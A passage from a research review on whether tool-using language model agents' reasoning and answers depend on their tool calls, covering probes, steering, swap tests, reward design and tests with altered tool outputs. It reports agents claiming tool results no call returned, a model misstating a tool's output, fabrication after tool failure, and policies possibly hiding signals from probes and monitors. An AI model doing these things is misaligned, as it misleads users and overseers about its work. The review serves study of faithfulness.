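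The division into single-pass and step-by-step decisions is useful but too simple. Both findings could hold for the same call, since an early leaning can shape the reasoning, which can then strengthen, weaken or overturn that leaning. Sun and colleagues found some evidence that text affects even the decision to call a tool. They used their probe to choose one of two opening sentences for the response, saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Across the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The Llama models partly ignored the sentence, so the effect of the text varied by model.

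Rewarding reasoning can affect the tool call more when the model has to combine earlier results or apply a rule than when the request alone nearly determines the call. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which trained a policy on such rewards.

### Reasoning that leads an agent away from a tool

Reasoning that influences calls can also make them worse. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested a system in which one model plans and delegates work to others that search the web, run code or read files. They compared it with the planner's reasoning on and off, using Qwen3-8B for every role.

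Their examples show several ways in which reasoning got in the way:

- **Skipping the tool:** on a computational problem, the planner worked out a confident but wrong answer in its reasoning. Without reasoning, it correctly used the code tool.
- **Distorting the query:** the planner's reasoning settled on a strong guess about part of a question, and its search looked for confirmation of that guess. Without reasoning, it made a neutral query and found the answer with one search.
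- **Giving up early:** the planner reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and returned a disclaimer instead of the one-word answer, without trying to search for it.

A policy could fail in the same ways on the grandfather question. If it settles on the wrong La Trémoille as the father in its reasoning, it may next search for that man's father. If it decides that genealogical records are unlikely to be online, it may not search at all.

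Żywot and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Reasoning helped overall, raising accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a test of general questions that often need tools, and from 20.0% to 55.0% on competition mathematics. It also reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. On the GPQA science questions, calls fell from 72 to 5 while accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.6%, so most of the calls that reasoning removed were probably unnecessary.

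Sun and colleagues' results are less favourable. On hard tasks, defined as those a model almost never solves without a tool, telling the models to use tools only if necessary reduced calls by 0.04 per task and accuracy by 1.9 points. When the models also had to reason first about whether they needed a tool, calls fell by 0.70 per task and accuracy by 23.2 points.

Part of that drop comes from a failure in the opposite direction. The two Llama models correctly decided to call a tool and wrote that they would, but never produced a valid call. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. A reward that grades the stated intention could also give credit to an attempt that decides to search but never does.

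When a trace argues against using a tool, that argument may not be why the agent didn't use it. In one steering experiment, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Qwen3-4B originally called the search tool after five sentences of reasoning. When a steering vector pushed it away from tool calls, it questioned whether the tool also needed the state, wrote almost three times as much, and asked the user for more details. The trace looks like ordinary overthinking, but the researchers know that the vector triggered it. In Żywot and colleagues' cases, the comparison with the same planner without reasoning makes it more likely that the reasoning was to blame, although single examples cannot rule out chance.

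### What the experiments do not cover

All of these experiments use open models. Those in the steering and swapping experiments have 4 to 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot run these tests on most commercial models. A stronger model might make more decisions in a single pass, or it might use its reasoning for harder problems and depend on it more. The available results do not show which effect would be larger.

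The tasks are also simple. The file system has four files, and its full history always stays in the context. Deciding whether to call a tool is only one part of using it, and Gong and colleagues did not check whether the calls they induced had sensible arguments. A research agent has to choose queries, interpret results and change its plan over dozens of turns, and how much it depends on the written reasoning could differ at each step.

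The most important gap for process rewards is that none of these studies compares the same policy before and after training with a PRM. *PRIOR* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it follows the reasoning before tool calls through reinforcement learning. In two of its three groups of models, the attempts that still used tools after training had longer reasoning before each call than before training. But length is a poor measure of whether the call depends on the reasoning, since the Pleasanton trace grew longer when the researchers pushed the decision from outside.

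Mouseli and Moayedi's swap test could fill the gap. A researcher could train one copy of a policy with scores for its thoughts and another with scores for its calls only, then use the same saved set of decisions to swap the reasoning between paired histories in both copies. If calls followed the swapped reasoning less often in the copy trained with thought scores, those scores would have made the reasoning less influential, even if it had become clearer and more accurate.

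Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest using their method more directly, by penalising a policy during reinforcement learning if a probe can predict its tool decision with high confidence before it has reasoned. They hope this would make the decision depend more on the reasoning, but they have not tested it. A policy might respond by moving the early signal to where the probe cannot detect it, much as the coding agents trained against a monitor learned to leave their plans out of the text. The penalty would also apply to easy requests, where users would want a quick, predictable decision.

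## What a tool's output can and cannot confirm about the reasoning

After a tool call, a trace often contains a remark such as "The program confirms that the answer is 42." A reader may infer that the program ran, that it returned 42, and that the model answers 42 because of that result. The software around the model records every call and its output, so the logs can confirm the first two claims. Testing the third takes an experiment, because the model may have reached that answer before the call.

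### What running code makes visible

Using code as visible reasoning goes back to *PAL* (2022), short for "program-aided language models". The model reads a problem in ordinary language and writes a program, which a Python interpreter runs to get the answer. With this method, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex scored 15 points higher on GSM8K than PaLM-540B did with written reasoning. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) groups PAL with Program of Thoughts, which works the same way, and with Binder, which writes database queries instead of Python.

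When a model writes that 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, it may have reached 12 in some other way. If it writes a program that multiplies the three numbers and the interpreter prints 12, that multiplication did produce the printed value, so the reader doesn't have to trust the model's account of how it computed this step.

But the output doesn't show why the model wrote that program. The model may have worked out from the question about face masks that those numbers should be multiplied, or it may have already settled on twelve and written code to match. Running without errors doesn't show that the program was the right one, either. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) examined how a model trained to use Python answered 60 competition problems. Programs that ran but had faulty logic accounted for 36.0% of its wrong responses, while 39.4% of its right responses contained code that failed to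 run.

A tool can also help to test whether a model follows its own intermediate results. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model passes a list of true-or-false judgements to a tool that applies the decision rule. The researchers change the list and check whether the tool call changes with it. Because the tool applies the rule exactly, a mismatch means that the model ignored the list. Without the tool, the test was harder to interpret, because the effect of an edit depended partly on whether the model could also get the answer from the original input.

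### Results that no tool returned

Some models generate reports of tool use that never happened. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce documented such reports in tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 attempts by 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results although no call had run. Much of this came from the software that ran the agents. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in one go, the software could accept the answer and end the attempt without running the call. The rates therefore reflect this setup as much as the models, but the agents did present values that no tool had returned.

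Gurram's scoring program checks which calls ran, with which arguments, and whether the values in the answer match what the correct calls return. Graders without this information miss many errors. On the same 306 attempts, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for words from a reference text and 5.6% under Gurram's stricter check. Gurram's program also disagreed with three human annotators on 18 attempts, and in eight of them the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. The annotators had only a description of each task to compare the answers with.

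A call can also run and return nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail every time. In 14.10% of responses, the model either gave a value anyway or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. The rate was 0% when the tool's response was marked as an error, but reached 45.3% when the response was marked as successful and the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]".

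These figures include responses that only repeat the unusable text as if it were the value, which would mislead few users. One added sentence in the prompt cut the rate to 0.87% by requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded.

### When the answer and the log disagree

Suppose the policy writes "The program confirms 42" and answers 42, but the log contains 41. The table compares this attempt with two others that ran the same program. The reward for reading the result is 1 if the thought reports the logged number correctly and 0 otherwise.

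| Thought after the call | Answer | Outcome reward if 42 is right | Outcome reward if 41 is right | Reward for reading the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The program confirms 42" | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The program returned 41 but skips a case, so it should be 42" | 42 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The program returned 41" | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reward for the call alone would be the same in all three rows because the program is the same. It would be 1 if the judge considered the program sound and 0 if the judge found a mistake.

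If 42 is the right answer, the program is faulty, and the outcome reward is the same for the false report and the honest correction. Training on outcomes alone would reinforce false reports whenever the policy's own calculation is more accurate than its program. A reward based on whether the thought after the call contains a known fact, like Long and colleagues', might also reinforce the false report, because the thought contains 42. Comparing the thought with the log avoids this problem and needs no answer key.

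Even a correct report does not settle the last claim. The policy in the third row may have worked out 41 before the call and might have answered 41 without it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) takes attempts in which the reasoning contradicts the code's output and uses a language model to classify which of the two the policy followed. This shows which value the answer matches, but the method does not apply when the reasoning and the output agree.

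Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a real case much like the first row. In a test, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose right answer was 491, but the model said that the tool had returned 491. The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the network influence one another and the output. The model had already computed 491 while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its reply.

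The researchers concluded that the model had not inserted the number in order to deceive. However, features associated with deception became active just after it wrote 491, which suggests that it then registered the report as false. Comparing the trace with the log shows that the report was false, but finding out where the 491 came from required access to the model's internals.

### Changing what the tool returns

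Researchers can test whether an answer rests on a result by changing the result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with 14 models and three tools:

- **Web search:** they rewrote the search results so that a plausible wrong value replaced the right one, for example a former German chancellor instead of the current one.
- **Sub-agent:** a second language model summarised documents, and the researchers replaced one headline claim in each summary with a false one.
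- **Code:** they changed every number in a program's output by a factor of up to two, and in half of the problems they also flipped the sign.

The table gives averages over the models. The last column covers only the items that a model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Right without the tool | Altered content in the answer | Same, for items the model got right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
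| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the clearest evidence that answers can depend on tool outputs, since the model could reach the right answer another way and still gave the altered one. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, but it passed on the tool's altered number in 60.2% of the problems it had solved. In the search test, four more advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the altered values on a subset of the questions.

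When the altered value doesn't reach the answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may never have relied on the tool or may have relied on it until it noticed the error. Most models called the code tool more often when its outputs were wrong, which suggests that they noticed something wrong. Following the tool is also sometimes sensible, since many of the search questions concern facts that change, and a model can't know what happened after its training.

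The reasoning often contained the right answer even when the final answer did not. When two Qwen reasoning models passed on an altered number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of attempts and the correct value in 73% and 64%, so someone who read only the reasoning might have expected the right answer. The reverse happened in the Opus 4.6 case, where the model's answer followed its own calculation instead of the tool's output. The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but Yang and colleagues had only summaries of those models' reasoning, so the two groups are not comparable. Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of the final answers with altered content warned the user.

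How a model receives information can matter more than the information itself. In a test with six models, 40.2% of answers contained an altered number when it came from a code tool, but 1.8% did when the user supplied the same output in a message. For web search, the two rates were similar. The conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from trust in code itself.

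### Replacing image crops

Researchers can run a similar test on models that zoom into images by replacing the requested part of the image with a random part. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six open models. The table shows their accuracy on V\*, a test of small details in large images.

| Model | No tool | Tool | Tool with random crops | Attempts that ran out of calls with random crops |
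|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

What the crops showed made no difference for DeepEyes. The last three models did far worse with random crops than with no tool at all, so they must have lost more than the benefit of zooming. They often detected that a crop did not match their request, repeated the request and ran out of calls. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered some of the accuracy lost relative to normal tool use, but not most of it.

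To measure what a single crop contributes, Wang and colleagues interrupt the model after a call and read its probabilities for the answer options. The gap g is the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one. The visual evidence gain of a call is

gain = g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

For DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, a difference of only 0.053. About 87% of the improvement therefore came from making a call, whatever it returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the improvement came from the content of the crop.

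Wang and colleagues then classed an attempt as "Calling Without Looking" if the model was already almost certain of the right answer before its first call, or if no crop had a gain of at least 0.01. This covered 72.8% of DeepEyes's attempts on V\*, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 34.6% of Mini-o3's. In about 58% of such attempts, the model had already settled on its final answer in the thought before the call. Dong and colleagues saw a more blatant form of this in policies that wrote the answer before calling the tool.

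Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's tool calls added nothing, yet its accuracy fell sharply with random crops. This is probably because a correct crop changes little when the model is already confident, while a wrong one leads it to search again. An answer that changes when the output is altered therefore doesn't prove that the genuine output was needed. Comparing the model with and without the tool is a better test of that, and in that comparison the tool added 6.9 points.

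Other measures of faithful tool use are less strict. *CodeV* (2025) counts a right answer as faithful if GPT-4o finds the object in question in at least one of the crops. That measures whether the model looked in the right place, so a model that was already certain of its answer and ignored the crops would pass. By contrast, *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) took the 77 cases where an agent had adopted an image region as evidence and masked that region. The agent's predictions became significantly worse, so it had used what it found, at least in those cases.

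### Training the answer to depend on the result

Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards cause much of the problem, since a right answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used the crop. Testing this would require training runs that differ only in the reward, which they haven't done. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* offers some indirect support, finding that most of the improvement from training with a zoom tool came from the model's own ability and that training mainly made the tool less harmful.

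One remedy keeps the outcome reward and changes the training data. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) estimates during training how much the zoomed-in evidence helps and selects examples accordingly. Wang and colleagues suggest rewarding each tool call by its visual evidence gain.

Under that reward, a policy could raise the gain by doing worse with random crops. If g is 0.9 after the real crop and 0.6 after a random one, the gain is 0.3. If the policy learned to follow whatever the crop showed, g might fall to 0.1 after a random crop, and the gain would rise to 0.8 even though its answers after the real crop were no better. Its answers would depend more on the tool, but a faulty tool would also mislead it more easily.

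Training a policy to resist faulty tools has also proved difficult. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three models on a mixture of correct and altered search results, rewarding right answers. The rate at which the models adopted altered values fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in one model and rose slightly in the other two. Training on pairs of responses, in which the preferred response resisted the altered result, lowered the rate in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points.
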